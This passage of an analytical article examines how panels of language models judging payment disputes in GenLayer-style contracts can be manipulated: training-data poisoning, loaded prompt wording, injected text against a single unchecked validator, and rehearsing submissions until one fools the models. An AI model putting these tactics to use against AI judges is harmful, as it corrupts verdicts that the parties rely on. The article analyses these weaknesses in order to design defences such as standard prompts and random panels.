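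Some companies also have more than one role. GenLayer announced a partnership in which Aleph Cloud would supply computing power for the models and also serve as a validator. A fault or policy change at Aleph Cloud could therefore affect its own vote and its customers' votes at the same time. The arrangement is convenient for a test network, and nothing suggests that the company has misused it.

GenLayer wants a variety of models and suggests that its foundation could reward operators who run the least-used ones. Operators would then have a reason to claim they run a rare model while running a cheap one, so the network would need proof of which model ran. Variety also means including some weaker models. The company also plans to offer default settings based on whatever works best, which will tend to lead operators to make the same choice.

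A slower way to influence models is to plant text where their developers will collect training data. a16z crypto considers this possible but costly and uncertain, since the attacker has to act long before the contract exists. It wouldn't be worth doing for $500, but it might be for someone who expects to bet on the same subject for years. Because developers collect much of the same public text, one planted story could reach several companies' models.

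### Tilting the question

The contract's author can favour one side through the wording of the prompt, without changing the evidence or the models. Suppose five models estimate the chance that the article meets the guidelines at 55%, 60%, 60%, 65% and 70%. If the author makes payment depend on whether the article "probably" meets the guidelines, all five will vote for the writer. If the author changes "probably" to "clearly", and the models take that to mean at least 75%, all five will vote for the client. Both verdicts look decisive, even though the models' estimates are the same.

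A prompt can also bias the decision by what it asks the model to do first. A model that has first listed every departure from the guidelines is probably more likely to refuse payment than one that has first summarised what the article does well. Neither instruction is dishonest, and a company could ask for the list of departures in all its contracts because its lawyers want a thorough review.

The contract's developer also decides how much of the panel takes part. According to GenLayer, a developer can save money by turning off the comparison between validators and accepting the leader's answer. Injected text then has to fool only one model, and a writer who saw the word "panel" in a contract might never learn that the comparison was turned off.

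One fix is to stop the parties from writing the prompt themselves. A freelancers' association and a group of publishers could agree on a standard prompt, publish it, and test it on old disputes to see how often each side wins. Neither party could then add a loaded word such as "clearly". But a standard prompt suits unusual jobs poorly, and once thousands of contracts use the same one, it becomes worthwhile to look for a text that defeats it.

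### Openness lets people rehearse

Andrew Hall's proposal for a16z crypto publicly fixes both the model and the prompt. GenLayer instead keeps the model secret, which it calls "a security property". If the model is public, the writer can inspect it but can also practise misleading it. He can't inspect a model that the network keeps secret.

Practising on the named model can be legitimate. If a writer uses it to find that his third paragraph contradicts his ninth, he can fix the article before he submits it, and the client gets a better piece. But practice can mislead the panel when the model's verdict depends on things that don't matter, such as small differences in wording. Suppose each version of a weak article has a 30% chance of passing for this reason. A writer who tries ten versions at home has a 97% chance of finding one that passes. He will submit that one, and the panel's verdict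 on it will be almost no evidence of its quality.

The party who writes last has the advantage. Once the client has the article, they can test different complaints against its exact text until the model reliably outputs "refund". The contract could require both sides to submit sealed statements at the same time, but then neither could respond to the other.

Open models are the easiest to practise attacks on, because anyone can run them in private as often as they like. The company behind a commercial model can see the attempts and may stop an obvious attacker. But it may also withdraw that version of the model before the contract ends, leaving the parties without the model they agreed on.

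Secrecy doesn't stop attackers from rehearsing either. Anyone can write a contract, submit texts to GenLayer's network and see how the validators vote. If a verdict costs five cents, 200 attempts cost $10. Random panels and varied settings make the results noisier, so an attacker needs more attempts, but will still find a text that beats most panels. This is too much trouble for most single articles, but a small expense for a company that expects thousands of disputes.

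A compromise is to publish the prompt and a list of, say, ten models, and draw five of them at random only after both sides have submitted everything. The writer can inspect every possible judge, but a text tuned to one isn't enough. If the text fools three of the ten, it will win a majority of the five about 8% of the time. If it fools six, it will win 74% of the time, and if it fools all ten, it will always win. The network would also have to keep ten models available and prove that the right five ran, and the parties would lose some of the predictability that Hall values.
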